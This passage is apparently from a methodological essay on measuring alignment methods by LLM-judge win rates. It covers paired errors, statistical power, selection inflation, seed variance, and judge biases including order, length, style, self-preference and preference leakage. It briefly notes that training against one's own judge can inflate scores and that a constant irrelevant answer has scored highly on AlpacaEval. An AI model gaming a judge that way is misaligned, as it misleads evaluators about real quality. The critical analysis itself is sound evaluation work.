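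This calculation ignores the fact that both methods answered the same prompts. A weak reference summary makes winning easy for both methods, and a strong one makes it hard for both. If the 100 prompts happen to include many weak references, both win rates go up and the gap hardly changes. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one method's score from the other's on each prompt and calculates the standard error from these differences $d_i$:

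$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across prompts. It is 0 if success on a prompt by one method tells you nothing about the other, and 1 if their scores always rise and fall together. For the TLDR gap, the correlation makes a large difference:

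| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.5 points | 1.6 | −2 to 23 points |
| 0.25 | 5.7 points | 1.9 | −1 to 22 points |
| 0.5 | 4.6 points | 2.3 | 1 to 20 points |
| 0.75 | 3.3 points | 3.2 | 4 to 17 points |

The gap exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors when the correlation is above about 0.32. Hosseini and colleagues don't report the prompt-level correlation, so a reader can't tell which row applies.

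A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic if each method gives only one answer per prompt. Random variation in an answer affects only one method's score, so it doesn't cancel when the scores are compared. In Miller's earlier example, where chances of success are evenly spread, single verdicts on two methods would correlate at only 1/3 even if both methods had the same chance on every prompt.

However, the judge compared each pair of responses in both orders, and the resulting draws lower the standard error. If 40% of the comparisons were draws for both methods, roughly the share on HelpSteer2 with the small Qwen model, the unpaired error would fall to 4.8 points and the gap would be 2.2 standard errors. The TLDR improvement is probably real, but the two published win rates aren't enough to establish it.

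This doubt doesn't arise on HelpSteer2, where the gap is 24.7 points, or about 3.6 standard errors even if we ignore pairing and draws. On UltraFeedback the gap is 24.9 points, or about 3.8 standard errors.

One of the smaller gaps in the same paper is between best-of-Nash, which scored 68.0%, and ordinary best-of-N, which scored 64.0%. This comparison bears most directly on the argument for preference models over single scores. If it also used 100 prompts, the unpaired gap is 0.6 standard errors, and, assuming no draws, the correlation between the two methods' results would have to exceed 0.9 for the gap to be significant.

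Best-of-Nash also led the simpler average-chance rule by 1 point on TLDR. The two methods' scores must be highly correlated here, because the methods picked the same answer in about 74% of the samples that Hosseini and colleagues checked, and identical answers give a difference of zero. If the remaining quarter behave like ordinary comparisons, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points instead of 6, which is still three times the gap.

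### Counting only the prompts where the methods differ

When every comparison ends in a win or a loss, a paired analysis comes down to counting. Suppose an old method beats the opponent on 63 of 100 prompts and a new one on 74. Those totals are compatible with very different patterns:

| Result on the prompt | Strong overlap | Almost no correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both methods win | 60 | 47 |
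| Only the new method wins | 14 | 27 |
| Only the old method wins | 3 | 16 |
| Neither wins | 23 | 10 |

Prompts on which both methods win or both lose carry no information about which is better. If the methods were equally good, each of the other prompts would be as likely to favor one as the other. The sign test calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. This is about 1.3% of the time for a 14 to 3 split and about 13% for 27 to 16. The same two win rates are therefore strong evidence of a difference with the first split but weak evidence with the second.

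McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947, is a quick approximation to the sign test. If $b$ prompts favor one method and $c$ the other, it compares

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

with 3.84, the 5% threshold. The two patterns give 7.1 and 2.8. The exact sign test is safer when fewer than about 25 prompts differ, which is common on small prompt sets.

The sign test loses some information when there are ties. It treats a prompt where one method wins and the other ties the same as a prompt where one wins and the other loses. The standard error of the differences keeps the half points for ties, so it fits the usual win rate better.

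For wins and losses, a paper can publish just the four counts in the table, instead of every verdict, and readers can still run these tests. Miller suggests reporting the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation for each pair of models.

### Head-to-head or through a common opponent

A researcher can show the judge the two methods' answers side by side instead of comparing each method with a common opponent. This is usually more efficient when the methods are of similar quality.

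Suppose the Bradley–Terry model holds and a new method raises the reward by 0.2. In a direct comparison, the new method beats the old one 55% of the time, with a standard error of 5.0 points on 100 prompts. Now suppose each method is instead compared with a common opponent exactly as good as the old method. The win rates are 50% for the old method and 55% for the new one, so the gap is again 5 points, but its standard error is 7.1 points if the two methods' results on the same prompt are uncorrelated. Matching the precision of the direct comparison then takes twice as many prompts, with two comparisons on each instead of one. The common opponent gives a more precise estimate of the gap from the same prompts only if the correlation exceeds 0.5.

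An improvement is even harder to detect when the opponent is badly matched. If the old method already wins 90% of the time, the same improvement in reward raises the win rate by only 1.7 points, with a standard error of 4.1. Detecting it would take nearly six times as many prompts as a direct comparison.

A common opponent still makes sense when there are many methods to compare, or when other researchers want to add their own later without rerunning the old ones. Many papers mix the two designs. *PLC-DPO* proposes a DPO variant that tries to detect reversed or uninformative preference labels during training, and reports the win rate of every method against plain DPO. This directly tests whether each variant improves on DPO, but the variants can be ranked among themselves only indirectly, with DPO as the common opponent.

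In the paper's check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the new method won 61.3% of comparisons with DPO on 80 Vicuna prompts, about 2 standard errors above 50%. A rival variant called ROPO won 55.0%. The two win rates differ by about 6 points, with an unpaired standard error of almost 8 points. The check is therefore much stronger evidence that the new method beats DPO than that it beats ROPO.

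### How many prompts it takes

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and a 5% risk of detecting a difference when there is none.

To count as significant, the measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time. For the experiment to succeed 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Solving for the number of prompts gives

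$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the true gap and $V$ is the variance of the difference on a single prompt. Near a win rate of 50%, with no ties and no correlation, $V$ is 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 halves it.

| True gap | Prompts needed, unpaired | Prompts needed, correlation 0.5 | Power with 100 prompts, unpaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | 100 | 50 | 81% |
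| 10 points | 390 | 200 | 29% |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 790 | 11% |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 4,900 | 6% |

A hundred prompts are thus about right for finding a 20-point gap but nearly useless for finding a 2-point gap, since 5% of such experiments would look significant even if there were no gap.

Miller's version of the formula also allows for several answers per prompt. Suppose two methods' chances of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts and one answer per prompt, the comparison has 80% power to detect a gap of 18 points. With ten answers per prompt, the detectable gap falls to just under 10 points. This is because pairing already removes much of the variation between prompts, and the extra answers reduce most of what remains.

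In another example, Miller concludes that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and recommends that new tests have at least 1,000. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 as the variance of the difference. Its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. The recommendation is still sensible because most win-rate tests record single verdicts, which vary more than the continuous scores in the example.

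A test with low power misses many real gaps and tends to exaggerate the ones it detects. With 100 prompts and no pairing, a gap has to reach about 14 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, every significant result in the right direction overstates it, and these results average about 18 points. If researchers mostly publish significant gaps from small tests, the published results will overstate how well their methods work, even if they run every experiment honestly.

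The opposite mistake is to treat a gap that isn't significant as proof of equality. Hosseini and colleagues write that their two methods match the DPO model on TLDR. With 100 prompts, even if two methods had identical win rates near 73%, the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±12 points unpaired, or ±9 points paired with a correlation of 0.5. To show that two methods are practically equal, a researcher has to say beforehand how large a gap would matter, then use enough prompts for the whole interval to fall within that limit.

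### Picking the winner

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%. A developer tests each on 100 prompts, with independent errors (a standard error of 5 points), and reports the highest score. That score will average 57.7%, even though none of the checkpoints is better than the others.

| Number of equally good candidates | Average inflation of the best score |
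| --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |

The inflation is smaller when all candidates answer the same prompts, because an easy set raises every score and doesn't affect which one wins. With a correlation of 0.5 between the candidates' scores, the best of ten is inflated by 5.4 points. If some candidates really are better, the top scorer is more likely to be a good one, but its measured score is still likely to be too high.

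Tuning settings one at a time on the test prompts has the same effect. A developer who keeps only the changes that raise the score will gradually fit the method to those prompts and to random variation between runs. Choosing settings on one prompt set and reporting the result on a separate one avoids this. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct the problem, because it assumes that the developer picked the model before seeing its score.

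Selection matters less when the test is large and the gap between methods is wide. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, propose MixDPO, which applies DPO to answer pairs with a clear winner and supervised fine-tuning to close ones. On one training dataset, they tried five learning rates for each of four methods and reported the best result for each. MixDPO's raw AlpacaEval win rate was 20.6%, and DPO's was 12.2%. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, picking the best of five equally good settings raises the win rate by less than 2 points on average. Much of that increase should cancel because every method got five attempts, so selection on the prompts can't explain the 8-point gap.

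*PLC-DPO* shows how much a reported win rate could rise if an author picked the best of several versions. The paper trains 24 versions of its method, varying six settings one at a time. Their average win rates against DPO over three prompt sets range from 52.9% to 64.4%, with a mean of 59.3%. The default version, which the paper uses for its main results, scored 58.3%, so reporting the best version instead would have added about six points. Some of the variation between versions must come from the settings, but one run per version isn't enough to tell how much.

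### Many comparisons at once

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. A paper that makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good methods has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each gap has to reach about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. The HelpSteer2 result in the running example would still be significant, but a TLDR gap of 2.3 standard errors would not. The correction is stricter than necessary when the comparisons share prompts or models. A researcher can mostly avoid the stricter threshold by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

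Summaries of large tables need similar care. *PLC-DPO* compares methods over 57 combinations of training data, model and prompt set, and reports each method's average and worst result. The average is fairly stable, but the worst result is the lowest of 57 noisy numbers and will often come from one of the smallest prompt sets. The new method's worst result is 41.2%, on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, which is only about 1.6 standard errors below 50%. The highest worst result among the rival methods is 42.5%, and a difference of 1.3 points between two such minimums is very little evidence that either method is better.

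### Why a method needs several training runs

Everything so far concerns particular models, but a claim that DPO variant A is better than variant B is about training procedures. The same procedure can produce better or worse models because parts of it are random, such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce this variation, because it only measures the same model more precisely.

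*PLC-DPO* reports three seeds for three of its methods. The opponent is always the DPO model with the first seed, and the judge is an open reward model. The numbers after ± are standard deviations between seeds:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 prompts) | UltraFeedback (2,000 prompts) | Vicuna (80 prompts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7% | 46.9 ± 3.1% | 41.3 ± 7.8% |
| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9% | 55.8 ± 0.5% | 58.5 ± 2.5% |
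| The new method | 59.4 ± 1.5% | 54.8 ± 1.6% | 66.3 ± 7.0% |

The DPO row is the most informative because one of its three models is the opponent itself, which must score 50% against its own answers. The other two must therefore have averaged about 46% on AlpacaEval, 45% on UltraFeedback and 37% on Vicuna. On UltraFeedback, which has 2,000 prompts, their shortfall of nearly 5 points from 50% is about four standard errors. Retraining with the same method and data therefore produced a measurably different model, at least by this judge's scoring.

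The new method's lead over DPO is much larger than this variation between seeds, but its lead over ROPO is not. On AlpacaEval, the new method and DPO average 11.8 points apart, with a standard error between seeds of about 1.8. Compared with ROPO, the new method is 1.3 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 1.0 point behind on UltraFeedback. On Vicuna it leads ROPO by 7.8 points, which is about 1.8 standard errors. With only three runs per method, the standard deviations are so uncertain that a gap should reach about 2.8 standard errors to count as significant.

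For two methods with $R$ training runs each, the standard error of the gap is roughly

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{R}+\frac{V}{n}},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation between runs. Take $\tau$ to be 3 points, similar to DPO's on the two larger prompt sets, and assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' verdicts.

| Prompts | One run per method | Three runs per method |
| --- | --- | --- |
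| 100 | 6.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 10,000 | 4.3 points | 2.5 points |

With 100 prompts, repeating the training runs helps only a little in telling two methods apart, and adding prompts helps more. Beyond about 1,000 prompts, adding more hardly helps unless there are also more training runs. With one training run per method, a true gap of 5 points in win rate would be hard to establish with any number of prompts.

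Single runs are still common. The main results of *PLC-DPO* come from one run per method, and Tsai and colleagues also trained each of their models once. Best-of-Nash doesn't train the language model, so this problem affects it less, although its 64 candidate answers are also random. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their TLDR test with other components. A preference model with 0.4 billion parameters gave similar win rates to one with 8 billion, which is some evidence that the gain doesn't depend on one model that happened to do well.

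### Prompt sets and error bars in papers from 2026

Papers from 2026 differ widely in how many prompts they use and how they report uncertainty. At the small end, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) tests a change to DPO that pushes rejected answers down less once they are already very improbable. Most of the paper measures probabilities during training, but a pilot study uses GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 as judges to compare the outputs of models with and without the change on 30 prompts.

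The pilot contains 32 comparisons across two base models, four training objectives, two versions of the change and two judges. The changed models won more than half the time in all 32, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. If these were independent tests of equally good models, all 32 would favor the changed models about once in four billion attempts.

The 32 comparisons are far from independent. They all use the same 30 prompts, the two judges evaluate the same answers, and both versions of the change are compared with the same baseline model. A few prompts on which the baseline did badly could raise many of the win rates at once. On 30 prompts, a single comparison needs 21 wins, or 70%, to be significant in a sign test, and none of the 32 reaches that. A better analysis would average all the verdicts on each prompt and calculate a standard error from the 30 averages.

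Mouiche and Bahi ran each comparison twice, but with the same seeds for sampling and answer order, so the second run added almost no information. The published range is also hard to reconcile with this design, since neither 52.0% nor 68.7% is a possible share of 60 wins and losses. They fairly call the study a pilot and leave broader evaluation to later work. The consistent direction of the results is a reason to run a larger test, but the size of the improvement remains unknown.

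*PLC-DPO* uses a free reward model as the judge for its main results, on full prompt sets of up to 2,000 prompts. It also runs a check with Claude as the judge, but cost limited the AlpacaEval part of that check to 200 prompts. On those, the new method won 56.8% against DPO, just under 2 standard errors above 50%, while ROPO won 56.5%. This helps show that the main result doesn't depend entirely on one judge, but it can't confirm that the new method ranks above ROPO.

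Pang and colleagues go further than most by publishing standard errors for 16 models on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts. With LLaMA-3 as the base model, MixDPO's raw win rate is 36.7%, compared with 30.4% for the next best method, SelectiveDPO. The published standard errors are 0.92 and 1.76 points, but they should be about 1.70 and 1.62 by the win-or-loss formula, which the other 14 values fit. With the recalculated errors, the 6-point gap is still about 2.6 standard errors, even before pairing the two methods' results by prompt.

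With Mistral as the base model, the evidence for MixDPO is much weaker. MixDPO scored 6.7% and the next best method 5.5%, a gap of about one standard error. Plain DPO scored 4.7%, which puts MixDPO only 1.7 standard errors ahead of it. Pang and colleagues describe MixDPO as consistently better across both base models, but on raw win rate their standard errors clearly support this only for LLaMA-3. Paired standard errors might have settled the Mistral case, and the verdicts needed to calculate them already existed.

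Their standard errors are also for the raw win rate, while the paper emphasizes the length-controlled one. These errors measure how much the score would vary with other prompts, not with another training run.

### When a small prompt set is enough

The best argument for only 100 prompts is that they are enough to detect large effects. Detecting a true gap of 25 points with 80% power takes about 60 prompts, even without pairing. A small test can therefore confirm that a method turns a poor model into a good one, and a developer who only cares about improvements of that size loses little by missing smaller ones.

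The cost of judging is a weaker reason to use a small prompt set than it used to be. Detecting a 5-point gap with 1,570 prompts, two methods and both answer orders takes 6,280 verdicts, or about $85 at the price of AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge. Judging dozens of settings would cost much more, but the final comparison between two methods is usually affordable.

Generating the answers can take far more compute. For each prompt, Best-of-Nash draws 64 answers and runs the preference model on 2,016 pairs. That comes to 6,400 answers and about 200,000 pairs for 100 prompts, or about 100,000 answers and more than 3 million pairs for 1,570 prompts. A small prompt set is therefore reasonable for methods like this, and pairing and direct head-to-head comparisons become more valuable because they get more information from each prompt.

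Small sets also work well for early screening. Suppose a developer tests 20 candidate settings, one of which is 10 points better than the rest, on 100 prompts each, with independent 5-point errors. The best setting comes first only about 56% of the time, but it is among the top five about 89% of the time. It is therefore much safer to keep five candidates and test them on a larger set of fresh prompts than to pick a winner from the first test. The fresh prompts also remove the score inflation caused by the first selection, although using them to choose the best of the five adds a smaller amount back.

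## Systematic errors of model judges, and methods trained on their own judge

Using more prompts reduces sampling error but not judge bias. That bias distorts a comparison between two alignment methods only if it affects them differently. For example, a judge's preference for long answers distorts the comparison a lot when one method has taught the model to write twice as much, but little when both methods produce equally long answers.

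### Answer order

Order bias is easy to measure, because a judge that changes its verdict when two answers swap places must be wrong at least once. Zarei and colleagues had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. All summaries were about a tenth of the article's length, and ties were not allowed. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 24–53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

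In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, mostly favored the first summary when the article came before the two summaries, and the second when the article came after them.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they see no clear difference in quality. Consistent with this, disagreement between verdicts in the two orders fell by 44–65% when the judges could answer "equal" and had to assess each criterion separately. However, the pairs with contradictory verdicts were hardly more similar in wording or structure than the others, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

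Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured order bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench. When each pair is shown in both orders, a judge without this bias picks the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from that rate by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, so checking whether a judge repeats its verdicts doesn't reveal the bias.

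A judge's position bias can vary widely between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. On summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 795 pairs for which the model picked the same position in both orders, and it picked the second position in 794 of them.

Asking the judge in both orders keeps the bias from helping either method, but it also shrinks real differences. Suppose a judge decides by position on half the prompts, so that those count as draws, and a new method wins 60% of the rest. Its overall win rate is then 55%. The draws also lower the standard error, but detecting the lead still takes about twice as many prompts as with a judge that has no order bias.

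### Length

Longer answers are often more complete, so judges may treat length as a sign of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested judges on pairs of equally good answers. The judges rewarded answers that seemed to have more substance but penalized obvious filler.

Recent measurements of length bias vary widely. In a study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, even though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. The share fell to 57% when they used a fixed length budget to equalize the summaries' lengths. The study had no human ratings, so some of the longer summaries may have deserved to win.

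*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested model judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 70B preferred the longer version 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 40 points more often. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter version, but with only 50 pairs this could easily be chance.

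Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges, with correlations of about 0.01 or less. But with 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02, so results this close to zero for every judge are surprising and may come from how the study calculated them. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalizing beyond their set-up.

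AlpacaEval's length control clearly helps against simple manipulation, such as telling a model to answer in more detail. The main objection is that it may also discount real quality.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) shows that length and quality are hard to separate even with human raters. In its original comparisons, the better answer was almost always the longer one, and people preferred it 70.3% of the time. With new versions in which the better answer was shorter, people preferred it 43.7% of the time. If quality and length each have a fixed effect, quality accounts for 7.0 percentage points of the original 20.3-point lead over 50%, and length for 13.3.

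The 13.3 points should not all be attributed to bias, because the longer answers may have contained more useful analysis, and producing new versions at a target length may have changed their quality. Length control raises the same problem when alignment methods are scored. If a method teaches a model to include a step it previously omitted, its answers become both longer and better, and the adjustment for length may remove part of the improvement.

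*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tests a correction that also treats the advantage of more elaborate answers as bias. The experiment controlled the true quality of every item, so the correction's success could be checked, but on ordinary prompts nobody knows how much of the advantage is bias.

Zarei and colleagues took another approach, giving all models the same length limit and having them redo answers that missed it. This tests how well a model uses a fixed amount of space, but not how well it chooses the length of an answer.

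### Style and substance

For four of Soumik's five judges, formatting mattered more than length. Each judge compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the markdown version by 76 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68, and GPT-4o by only 10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges other than GPT-4o chose it 73–97% of the time. The human check is small, but the 40-point gap at the upper end is too large to dismiss.

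Researchers can strip the formatting from both answers before judging, or adjust for it by regression as they do for length. Soumik also tried a general remedy that combined a list of criteria, step-by-step reasoning and judging the answers in both orders. It raised agreement with human labels by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not significantly for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the gain may come from the judges declaring more ties, since the human labels also include ties.

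In *Style Outweighs Substance*, an influential early study of this problem, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges on Arena-Hard for an overall preference and for separate preferences on style, completeness, conciseness, correctness and safety. Across the tested models, the style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. This alone is weak evidence that style drives the overall preference, because the same judge gave both ratings and its overall impression may have influenced its rating of style.

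Their second experiment is more convincing because they altered all the answers of the best-scoring model and measured how much its score fell.

| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
| --- | --- |
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A single wrong fact is easier to miss than sarcasm throughout a response, so the judge may have missed the errors rather than detected them and given them little weight. Either way, a method could make a model noticeably less accurate with little effect on its win rate.

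Feuer and colleagues also compared three models before and after DPO, using the judge's score on Arena-Hard and 19 tests with answer keys, which they grouped into three areas.

| Data for supervised fine-tuning | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety | Judge's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
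| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose for all three models while their world knowledge fell. Changes in instruction-following were within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became much safer. DPO optimizes for preferences rather than knowledge, so the higher scores aren't necessarily wrong, but someone who read them as general progress would have missed the loss of knowledge.

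Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, reached a more favorable result for questions with known answers. They ranked between 10 and 27 models on each of five benchmarks by pairwise verdicts, without showing the judge the correct answers. On four of the benchmarks, these rankings differed from rankings by accuracy in the order of only 6–9% of model pairs. Adjusting for length, formatting and a shared model family hardly changed the rankings.

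On about 58% of the pairs, though, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose based on something other than correctness. One such factor was repetition. Some models keep going after their final answer and repeat parts of it, or even the question. Remeli and Hardt added repetition to answers in 500 pairs, with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. It picked answer A in 65% of the original pairs, in 29% when A had added repetition, and in 81% when B had it. When only one of the two answers was correct, repetition had no clear effect.

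Repetition is a flaw, so penalizing it isn't necessarily a bias. But a method that only taught a model to stop before it starts repeating itself could raise the model's win rate a lot without making it answer more questions correctly.

These results are compatible with those of Feuer and colleagues. Remeli and Hardt compared models that differed in accuracy, so correctness decided many pairs. Feuer and colleagues mostly compared versions of one small model, which probably contain roughly the same knowledge. Researchers who compare alignment methods usually start from a single base model too, so style can decide more of their comparisons. Remeli and Hardt also leave open whether their result holds for open-ended requests.

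### Preference for related models

Judges often favor their own answers or those of models from the same developer, but researchers disagree about why. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews the proposed explanations. A judge may recognize its own writing, or it may favor any text close to what it would have written. Its answers may also be better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested another explanation for apparent self-preference. If a question is too hard for a model, the model may give a bad answer and then, as the judge, fail to detect that the answer is bad. They took prompts on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how strongly the judge favored it anyway. They then repeated the measurement with an equally bad answer from a different model in its place.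 Only the difference between the two results can be self-preference. In their repeats of four earlier experiments, this control removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average.

On AlpacaEval, some self-preference remained. Gemma 2 9B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 43.5%, which was 22.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' equally bad answers. For Qwen 2.5 32B the difference was 11.9 points, and for the smallest Qwen models it was about zero. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because other models, rather than people, judged which answers were worse.

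Some newer judges still show the effect. *K-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on scientific requests and uses three judges, two of which are also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The other contestant judge, Grok 4.5, showed almost no preference for itself.

Self-preference mainly affects comparisons between different developers' models. If researchers apply two methods to the same Llama model, there is no obvious reason a GPT judge would favor either version, unless one was trained on GPT's output.

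### Preference leakage

Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a model because the judge, or a model related to it, supplied the training data. The trained model picks up some of the style and format of the model that generated its data, and the judge then rewards them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced the term and measured the effect in *Preference Leakage*.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model was fine-tuned on each set of answers. These students were then compared in pairs, with the models that wrote their training answers, their teachers, as judges. A student's leakage score is its win rate from its own teacher minus its average win rate from both teachers, divided by that average. For example, a student that gets 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other averages 50%, so its score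 is 10/50, or 20%. The published score is the mean for the two students in a pair.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers and Mistral 7B as the student, the score depended strongly on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the data's writer to the judge | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
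| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

If the average win rate is 50%, a leakage score of 23.6% means a student gets a win rate of about 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the other teacher. This 24-point gap is more than twice the gain that Hosseini and colleagues report on TLDR.

Leakage was much weaker, with a score of 5.2%, when the teachers didn't write the answers and only chose the better of two for DPO training. This result is reassuring for methods that use a judge only to rate answers, but it comes from one pair of teachers and one student model. The score rose with the share of training data that came from the judge, and Li and colleagues found no clear threshold below which leakage disappeared.

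The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. There may have been no leakage, but the score can only detect leakage that makes the two judges disagree. If both teachers write in a similar style and favor it as judges, they may overrate both students equally. The score also doesn't show which judge is closer to human opinion.

The judges did about as well as chance at recognizing their own students' answers. But 82% of the time, a small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer, so the answers do contain traces of the teacher. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove distinctive style. This lowered the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for students of GPT and Gemini, which suggests that much of the leakage comes from style.

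### GPT-4o as teacher, opponent and judge

Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o in all three roles. They ran their experiments in 2024 and published them in November 2026. Their method, Direct Nash Optimization, repeats the same round three times with new prompts:

1. The model in training writes five answers to each prompt.
2. GPT-4o scores these answers from 0 to 6, together with an answer that it wrote itself.
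3. The software pairs answers that scored at least 5 with answers that scored clearly lower.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.

GPT-4o's own answer was preferred in 23–67% of the new pairs, depending on the round. It was always listed last, so any order bias in the scoring would have affected it every time.

GPT-4o then judged the trained models on AlpacaEval by comparing their answers with its own. In some runs, a larger open-weight model (one anyone can download) from the student's family replaced GPT-4o as the scorer during training, but GPT-4o remained the judge.

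| Model | Scorer in training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 40.1% | 47.5% | 3,185 |
| Mistral 7B | before training | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral Large | 16.3% | 17.8% | 7,699 |

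The gains are too large to be sampling error. For Llama with GPT-4o as the scorer, the raw gain is about five standard errors even without pairing, so GPT-4o does rate the trained model's answers more highly. But the model was trained to get higher ratings from GPT-4o, and we can't tell from this result whether people would see an improvement of similar size.

We can't correct the result by subtracting a leakage score published by Li and colleagues. Their student models learned from either the judge's answers or its choices between answers, while here GPT-4o both scored every answer and wrote some of the preferred ones. Their score also compares two students under two judges, not one model's gain against a fixed opponent.

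GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent. If it favors its own answers, Llama's win rate may have been too low both before and after training. Training that made Llama's answers more like GPT-4o's would reduce this disadvantage, so the measured gain could be too large even if the final win rate is too low.

The runs with open-weight scorers retained 62% of the length-controlled gain for Llama and 82% for Mistral. On raw win rate, they retained about 94% for both, so the apparent loss depends heavily on the length adjustment. These runs show that the scoring step doesn't need GPT-4o, but not that 62% of Llama's gain is genuine and the other 38% is leakage. GPT-4o may have been the better scorer, and a 5-point difference between single training runs could be largely luck. Tsai and colleagues didn't record which model wrote the extra answer in these runs, so GPT-4o may still have supplied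 some of the training data.

The Mistral model's answers grew to more than five times their original length, yet its raw and length-controlled win rates are almost the same. Length may still have made a difference. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the opponent's, the regression has little basis for separating the effect of length from a general advantage. Tsai and colleagues didn't validate the adjustment for answers this long.

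Their comparison between methods is even harder to interpret. With Llama, the new method beat ordinary DPO by 8.3 length-controlled points. But the DPO model learned from GPT-4's ratings of answers by older models, while the new method learned from GPT-4o. The lead could come from a better algorithm, better data or more direct exposure to the judge. The trained Llama model also scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which hadn't gone through this training, so that result doesn't show that the smaller model is better.

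High scores on AlpacaEval don't guarantee good answers, since the same irrelevant answer to every prompt has scored very high.

### Choosing a different judge

An obvious remedy is to rescore the same answers with a different judge. This requires no new training and costs little for 805 prompts.

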